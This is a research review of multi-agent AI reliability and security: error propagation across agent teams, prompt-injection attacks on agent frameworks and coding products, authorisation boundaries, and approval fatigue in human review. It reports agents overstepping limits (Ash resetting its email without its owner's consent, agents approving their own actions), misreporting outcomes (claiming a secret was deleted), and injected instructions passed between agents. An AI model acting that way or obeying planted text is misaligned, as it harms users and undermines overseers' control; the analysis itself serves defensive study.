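A lower ratio doesn't always mean less harm. One defence, IntegrityGuard, compared each specialist's answer with its task and its tool results before passing the answer on. In the stock price scenario, it cut successful attacks from 44% to 6% and the ratio from 3.44 to 1.52, but global harm was 0.55 both with and without it. The ratio fell because measured local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36. Blocked answers may explain part of that rise, since they also count as deviations from the clean run. The share of harmless requests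 the system handled properly also fell, from 100% to 78%.

Some of the measured spread may also be ordinary variation, since the score counts changes in wording and a language model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. The researchers designed their errors to look plausible, but accidental errors may not look plausible. Still, an agent that relies on a false risk rating will make the same bad decision whether the error was deliberate or accidental.

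Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, asked whether they could predict how an error would spread from measurements of individual agents. They had three Qwen models answer questions in six kinds of team, including chains, debates and hierarchies. They compared clean and altered runs, and estimated how much a change in each agent's input changed its output. Their model multiplies these effects along each path through the team and adds the results. As a hypothetical example, if one agent passes on half of a distortion and the next passes on 60% of what it receives, 30% arrives by that path. If another 20% arrives by a different path, the total is 50%.

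The predictions ranked the experimental conditions fairly well. Their average rank correlation with the measured spread was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. So both an agent's own sensitivity to errors and its position in the team matter. Yu and colleagues also used the method to choose which agent should get extra reference documents. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over providing no documents, and increased the amount of text processed by 16%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent, because giving the documents to a different agent might also have helped.

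### Do teams make more errors than single agents?

None of this shows that teams of agents are less reliable overall than single agents. A team has more places where an error can enter, but also more chances to catch one. Controlled comparisons have found teams more reliable in some cases and less reliable in others.

The broadest is Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks. It covered 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, with the same tools and matched computing budgets. The results for a single agent and for a team led by an orchestrator, converted here from success rates to failure rates, were:

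| Type of task | Single agent failed | Team with orchestrator failed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 65% | 37% |
| Web research | 68% | 68% |
| Office tasks | 37% | 38% |
| Software repair | 48% | 49% |
| Terminal tasks | 66% | 72% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 43% | 72% |

The financial tasks were easy to divide among agents. One could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in order, and all four team designs did worse on them than the single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns, while the team assigned separate agents to find the recipe and check the inventory, though neither job needed one.

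The evidence is weak for terminal work, which is the kind most relevant to deleted files. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination on the software and terminal benchmarks, so each result has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also well behind current ones.

The orchestrator reduced some of the errors described above. Single agents overlooked something already established in 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with an orchestrator. Contradictions also became rarer. So delegation can lose context, but an orchestrator can also recover it by comparing several reports. When subagents could also talk directly to each other, misunderstandings and conflicts between agents rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

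The same study is the source of a claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the text the agents produced, and don't count failed tasks. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues put the ratio between teams and single agents at only about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the larger figures as broadly consistent with its own theorem. However, that theorem caps amplification at the number of agents, and the teams in the main analysis had at most four, so both figures exceed the cap and must measure something else.

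Yang and Shi's results are less favourable to teams. In a preregistered study of about 7,950 simulated conversations, an AI-played customer asked an airline, a shop or a phone company for help. The study compared a single agent with a team of three built from the same model: a database agent, a policy adviser and an orchestrator that talked to the customer. Among the 13 combinations of model and business that passed basic technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one.

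For safety, the kind of failure matters more than the score. The single agents wrongly changed a customer's record in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the teams did so in 43, a difference that could easily be chance. This gives little support to the argument that a second agent might stop such changes. In one combination the team halved wrongful changes, from 28 to 14, but it also ran out of budget or failed to act more often. The teams mostly failed by leaving work undone. They ran out of budget in 666 conversations, which never happened to the single agents, and they failed to make any change when one was needed in 268, compared with 126 for the single agents.

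The test was not entirely fair to teams, because the single agents had no budget limit in the main comparison. When Yang and Shi removed the team's limit in three combinations, the team roughly matched the single agents in two and still lost in the third. With a different model playing the customer, the team won one combination by 10 percentage points. The orchestrator also lacked the tool descriptions throughout. In a small test with the descriptions added, the share of orders that ran as written rose from about 25% to 72%, but the researchers did not repeat the full experiment. A better-designed team might do better, but this one shows how much a single missing piece of context can impair a team.

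In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, teams that mixed models did not consistently outperform teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average when they had an orchestrator, and 2 points higher when they debated as equals, largely because of their stronger member. The trial measured success, not whether mixing models kept agents from making the same mistakes, so a different model could still be useful as a checker.

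### Agents of Chaos: two weeks with six agents

*Agents of Chaos* studied agents that kept running, whereas a benchmark ends when its task does. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail. The agents had email accounts, Discord access, their own files and unrestricted use of a terminal. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

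Shapira and colleagues looked for individual failures, so their study shows that such failures can happen but does not estimate how often. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice. Under that advice, its agents are not meant for several users, and untrusted people should not have direct access to the agents' chat channels. A user who followed it would have avoided some of these situations.

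In the best-known case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash belonged to someone else, but it agreed, then revealed publicly that the secret existed. She asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset its email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice, and Ash went ahead without asking its owner. Ash lost access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

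Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website because the reset had affected only Ash's own machine. The next day Ash published its version of events on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another agent, outside the study, then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for accessing and deleting confidential information, apparently accepting that the deletion had happened.

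Other reports also made the situation sound better than it was. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking whether a file was up to date, it started two background programs that would run forever and announced that the setup was complete. In another conversation, it declared more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept responding. A person might notice that quickly, but an orchestrator that only reads the reports would probably move on to the next step.

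The agents also passed habits to one another. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, including a way around a website's block on automated visitors. This helped Mira, but the website might have objected. In a more serious case, Ash shared a set of rules with another agent without being asked. An outsider could edit those rules and had already planted harmful instructions in them.

Caution spread in the same way. A researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file; Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later discussed it, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira promised to refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files, so Mira may well have complied the next time someone asked.

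## What happens when a web page or file contains instructions for the agents?

The outsider who edited Ash's shared rules was using *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in a page, file or message. An agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer, only a place to leave text where an agent will probably read it, such as a product review, an email or a comment in a code repository. Planted instructions spread through a team of agents the same way honest errors do, except that the attacker has worded them so that agents will pass them on.

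### Why reading and obeying are hard to separate

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer's name, a well-written program sends the command and the name to the database separately, so if a customer types a database command into the name field, the database treats it as text and doesn't run it. Web browsers have a comparable rule, the same-origin policy, which generally stops one site's page from reading another site's data.

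A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and the web page it has just opened as one stream of text, and it generates its output from all of it. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give the user's words priority over text that a tool returns, which makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a web page. But this priority is a learned tendency that can fail on text unlike anything in the training data, whereas a database can keep commands separate from the data a customer enters, whatever that data contains.

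Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction outside the user's request. A user who asks an agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide, which a stranger wrote. The model has to judge which instructions serve the user's purpose, and a skilled attacker can write harmful ones that appear to. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, may never be fully solved, according to the news site The Decoder.

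### The confused deputy

A similar weakness was known long before language models. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described the *confused deputy*, a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write in a protected folder where the system also kept its billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change those records told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

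In a team of agents, an agent that reads a stranger's text can pass the instructions in it to an agent with more access. Suppose a browsing agent can only open web pages and a terminal agent can run commands. A page contains a request to run some program. The browsing agent can't run it, but lists it in its report as something the task requires. The report reaches the orchestrator under the browsing agent's name, and nothing in it shows that the request came from the page. The orchestrator then orders the terminal agent to run the program, and the order looks like any legitimate one.

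If agents with little access can get agents with more access to act for them without any further check, dividing access among several agents protects much less than its resemblance to least privilege suggests.

### Teams built on 2024 models

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) demonstrated the problem in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building agent teams. The AutoGen tests included Magentic-One. The teams ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, all from 2024, so the numbers are out of date.

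In each trial, the user made an innocent request, such as asking what a page or file contained. The page or file included instructions meant to make the team run a program that would give an attacker control of the computer. The researchers ran the trials in a closed laboratory setup and counted how often a team reached the point of running the program.

Attacks using malicious web pages succeeded 45% to 64% of the time when averaged across models, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator failed to stop any of the attacks. The averages may be a little low, since simple means of the per-model rates in the same table range from about 49% to 77%.

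Older injection texts, written to mislead a single agent, had success rates of 0% or 1% against these teams. The new attacks targeted the status reports that agents use to coordinate. An orchestrator relies on these reports to choose the next step.

GPT-4o's caution with direct requests did little to protect teams built on it. When a user openly asked for a program of this kind, the model refused 72% of the time and never ran it. But the teams ran the program in 58% to 90% of trials when it arrived through a web page.

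In some of the logged runs, one agent's refusal or warning did not stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-executing agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to go ahead. A refusal only helps if the next agent is told about it and treats it as a reason to stop. Magentic-One's progress ledger had no question that distinguished a refusal from any other lack of progress.

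After describing a harmless file, one team of agents began exploring the folder on its own, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of attacks on ten models, using 300 cases from five fields, including law and healthcare. Planted instructions were one of six attack types. Others altered the user's request or turned one of the agents malicious. On average, instructions planted in retrieved material succeeded in 27% of cases with Magentic-One and 56% when AutoGen's agents took turns in a fixed order.

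So an orchestrator may help, although Kavathekar and colleagues point out that it is also a single point of failure. The 27% is less reassuring than it looks because, with Magentic-One, no model refused more than 10% of the planted instructions. Most of the unsuccessful attacks were classified as cases where the system intended to comply but failed, so a more capable team might have carried them out.

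### Checking the action instead of the approval

A system can block a stranger's request even if none of its agents recognises that it came from a stranger. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a pipeline with four roles. A Supervisor passed each task along in a fixed order, a Researcher retrieved and summarised documents, a Validator read the summary and approved or refused the proposed action, and an Executor carried out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records. Only the Researcher and the Validator used a language model, Google's Gemma 4. The Supervisor and the Executor were ordinary programs, although the researchers call all four agents.

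The researchers put an authorisation boundary in front of the database, with two checks:

- **A signed token.** Each approval had to carry a digital signature that was valid for one task and one use.
- **A policy check.** A separate program looked up whether the rules allowed that action on those records. It never read the retrieved documents, so nothing in them could persuade it.

An action had to pass both. The researchers ran 60 tasks, 36 harmless and 24 unsafe, three times in each condition.

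They tried two attacks. The first simulated poisoned shared memory by replacing the Validator with a routine that approved everything and held the key for signing tokens. In the second, they planted a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved, so the Validator read the claim in a summary with no indication of its source. The *false alarm rate* in the table is the share of harmless tasks that the system blocked.

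| Attack | Boundary | Unsafe tasks that ran | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted Validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Corrupted Validator | On | 0% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49% |
| Forged approval, with a filter added | On | 0% | 7% |

In the first attack, the boundary stopped every unsafe task even though the Validator was still approving all of them. This result was almost guaranteed in the main experiment, because the policy check used the same labels that the researchers used to grade the results. Safin and colleagues repeated the test with a handwritten list of permitted actions that didn't use the labels, and again nothing unsafe ran. But the same group wrote the list and the tasks, and the list had to cover only 13 kinds of action. Such a list would be much harder to write for an agent with a terminal,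 and no such list can stop an attacker who wants something the rules allow.

When the study tested the two checks separately, every unsafe task ran with only the token check, and none ran with only the policy check. The token check failed because the attacker could sign its own approvals. A valid signature shows who issued an approval, but a corrupted agent can issue approvals too. Labeling every message with its sender would have the same weakness, because the label would correctly identify the browsing agent even when the request came from a stranger's page. Signatures should still help against attackers who don't have the key, but the study did not test that.

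The forged approval never led the Validator to approve an unsafe task, with or without the boundary, but it did make the Validator refuse about half of the harmless tasks. The drop from 59% to 49% is probably chance, because the boundary acts only after the Validator has approved something. Stopping half of a company's legitimate work does harm that a count of unsafe actions would not measure.

To reduce these refusals, the researchers added the filter in the last row, which they call an Observer. It was another call to the same model, placed between the Researcher and the Validator, and it deleted claims that somebody had already approved the task. False alarms fell from 49% to 7%. With the suspicious claims gone, the Validator also approved 3 of the 72 unsafe tasks (4%), but the boundary stopped them. The Observer removed 97% of the forged approvals, but the researchers had made them easy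 to spot. A subtler forgery might have got past both the Observer and the Validator, whereas the boundary does not rely on detecting forgeries.

### How well did the products of mid-2026 resist?

The agent teams in these studies ran on old or fairly small models. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, tried planted instructions on leading products, the latest public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July 2026. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it commissioned the evaluation and published the results in its announcement that auto mode was becoming the default. However, Trajectory Labs did not share the test scenarios with Anthropic.

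There were 72 scenarios, each run ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. Each product ran once with its automated reviewer and once in the mode that lets the agent act without one:

| Product | Model | Success with automated review | Success without it |
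|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% (average) |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

For Codex, the percentages correspond to 42 and 137 successful attacks out of 720. For Claude Code without a reviewer, 0.09% fits two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three models.

The large gap in these figures is between the models. The figures don't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better than OpenAI's. The Claude models resisted nearly everything by themselves, so their reviewer had almost nothing to catch, and the difference between two successful attacks and none could easily be luck. OpenAI's reviewer had far more to catch and seems to have prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

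Several details of the test affect how far that gap applies elsewhere. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test did not include the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. Their absence may matter most for Codex, because GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on tasks where it operated a browser through screenshots. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. This should have favoured Codex, unless Anthropic had since trained its newer models against the same weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran at its highest reasoning setting, while the Claude models ran at a setting described only as "high".

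A model may still be vulnerable even if no attack on it succeeded. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests. If all ten always had the same outcome, each model would in effect have faced only 72 attacks, and zero successes in 72 attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

The Codex results are also out of date. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the announcement, which could change the results. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a 5 August Codex update that made the reviewer's defaults safer for models with strong hacking abilities, but this may be a different change.

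OpenAI does not appear to have answered the evaluation publicly, but it has published its own results. In April, Trębacz and colleagues reported that Auto-review refused 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving stolen secrets, uploads to outside servers or an attacker's code. Across all categories, including destructive deletions and tampering with data, it refused 90.2%. They said most of the cases it allowed were not serious enough to block. But human and automated testers had found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warned against treating it as a guarantee.

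On 3 August, four days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published figures for the models themselves. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks hidden in material an agent retrieved succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to invent attacks, produced both kinds. It also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in an OpenAI office, and got it to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

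In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacks in retrieved material succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for the previous model. But OpenAI had also trained Astra on GPT-Red's attacks, so the model may do less well against attackers who use different methods.

### A fixed set of attacks and a determined attacker

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test soon afterwards. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, got Claude Code to run an attacker's code after a user asked it to summarise a web page. Claude Code was running Opus 5 in auto mode, one of the combinations that had blocked every attack in July. Rehberger tried three variants of the attack five times each, and they succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. The code contacted a server of the kind attackers use to control a machine remotely, then downloaded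 a program that opened the computer's calculator, which is a common way to show that an attacker could have run anything. In another version, the code in effect added an agent to the user's system by starting a second Claude session with its own tools. This session ran system commands and wrote files to the home folder.

Both results can be right. Trajectory Labs ran a fixed set of attacks that nobody had designed for the models under test. Rehberger worked on one product until an attack succeeded, chaining together steps that each looked harmless. Fifteen runs can't show how often an ordinary user would meet such a page, and Rehberger called the results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. The runs do show that the 0% result in July did not cover an attacker who studies the target first.

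Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company called auto mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier" and not a security guarantee. That is more modest than the announcement, which said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. With safeguards, that figure was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 24 attempts would give a 99% chance that at least one succeeded, so the attack probably worked early on some targets and never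 worked on others. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times, even without safeguards. A model's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the interface and the number of attempts.

Later models resist repeated attacks better. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. But an attacker can make many more than 15 attempts on an agent that works unattended. If the agent reads the same inbox every night, anyone who knows the address can send it a new message every day, and the owner may never look at the ones that failed. Planted text has also been used in real attacks, such as the supply-chain attack on Cline, a coding tool.

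Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, said in August that auto mode was better than constant approval prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose setup instructions look like those of other packages, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that an attacker could use to do harm. Rehberger came to much the same view after the test, and recommends running coding agents in a sandbox with strict control over what they can send out.

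## Does a person who approves each action catch the dangerous ones?

An approval prompt can stop an accident or a planted instruction only if the person who reads it recognises the danger. In one test, 1,053 paid software testers recognised it about one time in seven. They would probably do better on their own projects, but surveys of working developers suggest that many don't read closely there either.

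### What the person has to judge

An approval prompt usually shows the agent's proposed command, often as one line of code, with buttons to allow or refuse it. The person must judge what the command will do, whether the task requires it and whether it can be undone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that previews of the lines an agent will change are among the most informative prompts, but these previews accompany file edits. Prompts for commands are more common and give the least information.

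A short command can hide a lot. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine but permits whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

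People therefore rely on clues. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at requests they didn't expect. These clues work better for some accidents than for others. At PocketOS, a request to delete a storage volume during a routine job might well have made someone stop, but the deletion that erased 48,000 files would have looked like part of the task.

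### Why attention falls

Almost every prompt is harmless, so people get used to clicking yes and stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is usually called *approval fatigue*. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so alike that after a while they "stopped caring". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

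*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from before AI agents, which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine proposes, makes this worse. Of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, 32% said they watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable. That is reasonable for routine commands, but dangerous ones appear in the same kind of prompt, so users may miss them.

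### What Claude Code's users do

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a higher rate than the 93% Anthropic had reported in March, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The 97% approval rate helped persuade Anthropic to change Claude Code's default.

The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99 in 100 were harmless. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove carelessness either, because a user may reject a safe plan if they would rather do the job another way. Few people have such preferences about individual actions, such as how an agent lists the files in a folder.

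Users' settings are better evidence, because a setting can remove the prompt altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A narrow rule might cover a single formatting tool, but 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically as broad because the program can run shell commands itself. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of users could have had very broad rules. Over time, 62% of users had either skipped permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so nobody was reading prompts in those sessions.

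### The test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study to compare people with its automated reviewer. The testers worked in a test environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

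The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
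| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had refused the commands that auto mode missed at their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. Presumably some of the commands that auto mode missed looked harmless to people too. A human checker can miss the same dangers as a model, just as a second copy of the model can.

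Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more earlier prompts, they refused it about 5% of the time, while auto mode's rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers caught so few dangerous commands overall, because they missed about 83% even near the start. Part of the drop may also come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly may have reached 50 prompts more often, and Anthropic doesn't report assigning the timing at random.

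### How far the result applies

The testers had little to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and anyone who noticed the command could reasonably have assumed it wouldn't hurt anybody in a test environment. A developer whose own database is at stake has more reason to read a command before approving it.

The result also depends on which commands were used. In its account, Anthropic doesn't list them or say how many different ones there were, only that they were clearly dangerous. In real work an overeager action is often ambiguous, and a deletion that is right in one project may be disastrous in another. People who know the project might have an advantage in such cases, which this test could not measure. Anthropic also doesn't give a false alarm rate for either side in this test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands.

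Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and published the result a week before the product became the default. Willison (2026) pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. In March, Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action.

Still, if auto mode did equally well on real projects, people could match it there only by catching more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Some people may be that careful, but given the evidence on habits, most probably are not.

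Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each on the company's ten-point scale. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work, as Anthropic advises. If the safety system flagged trivial problems more often in auto mode, that would also lower the percentage there, even if auto mode prevented nothing.

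### What independent studies found

An experiment with a different kind of prompt found people much better at refusing. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went further than the user had asked, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three arrangements:

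| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The results partly depend on what counts as overreach. Of the people asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that phone call, they refused about 68% of the unrequested actions.

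Several differences from Anthropic's test probably helped Yan's participants. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Participants had just answered questions about what they would let an assistant do. More than a third of the actions went too far, so refusing was routine, and the day ended before participants could get very tired. A developer who reads raw commands for hours has few of these advantages.

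Setting rules in advance did not help. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who had no rules and had to decide on every action let 40% of the unrequested ones through. The reason is unclear, though people who had written rules may have felt they had already been careful enough. The comparison was also not fully random, because everyone recruited in a later round joined the rules group.

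Developers' own accounts are closer to Anthropic's findings. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often did this for at least one kind of action, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

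Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven kinds of action. But developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. Diffs may give people something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review actions closely. The survey results fit either explanation, and the volunteers who took part may not be typical developers.

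### Fewer and larger decisions

If reviewers' attention runs out, it makes sense to show them fewer harmless actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that a system that asks more often can be less safe. The testers' results show how this could happen. Suppose there are 10 dangerous actions among several hundred prompts. A tired reviewer who catches 5% of the dangerous actions will stop 0.5 of them on average. If a filter instead passes on only 20 prompts, 8 of them dangerous, a fresh reviewer who catches 17% of the dangerous ones will stop about 1.4 on average, even though the filter let two dangerous actions through without review.

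This result comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment on people. In Yan's study, cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not lead people to refuse a larger share of unrequested actions, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

An agent can also ask for approval less often if a person reviews its plan. A plan takes longer to read than a command, but it lets the person see the whole task before the agent acts and reject the overall approach, which is hard to do one prompt at a time. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on, apparently in some other way. But a plan describes only what an agent intends to do, and the agent can still carelessly delete files while carrying out a sensible step such as "tidy the project folder".

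### Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines plan review with selective prompts. The system adapts Magentic-One so that the user joins the team.

Before work starts, the Orchestrator asks the user about anything unclear, then shows them a plan that lists the agent responsible for each step. The user can edit the plan, and nothing runs until they accept it. They also have to accept any new plan the team needs later.

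While the agents work, the user can pause them or take over their browser, and the Orchestrator can ask the user for help if the other agents fail. An *action guard*, which Magentic-One lacked, decides which actions need approval. Developers label each type of action in advance by whether it can be irreversible. The system always asks before uploading a file and never before scrolling a page. A click might open a menu or pay for an order, so a language model judges whether to ask.

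When the team has finished, the user can check the answer against screenshots and a record of each step, or ask follow-up questions.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested this on 162 GAIA questions, with a language model playing the user. Without a user, the system answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user that had a human-written plan for solving each question, it answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Part of the gain may have come from the simulated user answering the question itself, which it did in 18% of tasks because the system had no answer. A simulated user without the plan but with a stronger model than the system's raised the score to 42.6%. These figures measure task success rather than safety, and a simulated user doesn't lose attention as a person might.

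Twelve real people then used the system for about an hour to order a pizza, collect tuna recipes and compare aquarium prices, all at the same time. Many edited the plans, usually to add their own preferences, though one admitted to being "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them. Half thought the system didn't need to ask before adding something to a shopping cart, while several wanted it to ask about payments, emails or subscriptions. Some found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had just requested. Many found long records of finished work overwhelming. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after noticing that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website.

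The safety test used 24 scenarios with risky requests, scams or planted instructions. With the default settings, none succeeded. The system consulted the user before risky steps, and its containers limited what an approved step could reach. This shows that the guard requested approval at the right moments, but not that a tired user would have refused. When the researchers switched the protections off, planted instructions succeeded in several ways, including getting the agent to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions, bypassing the user.

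### Interrupting instead of approving

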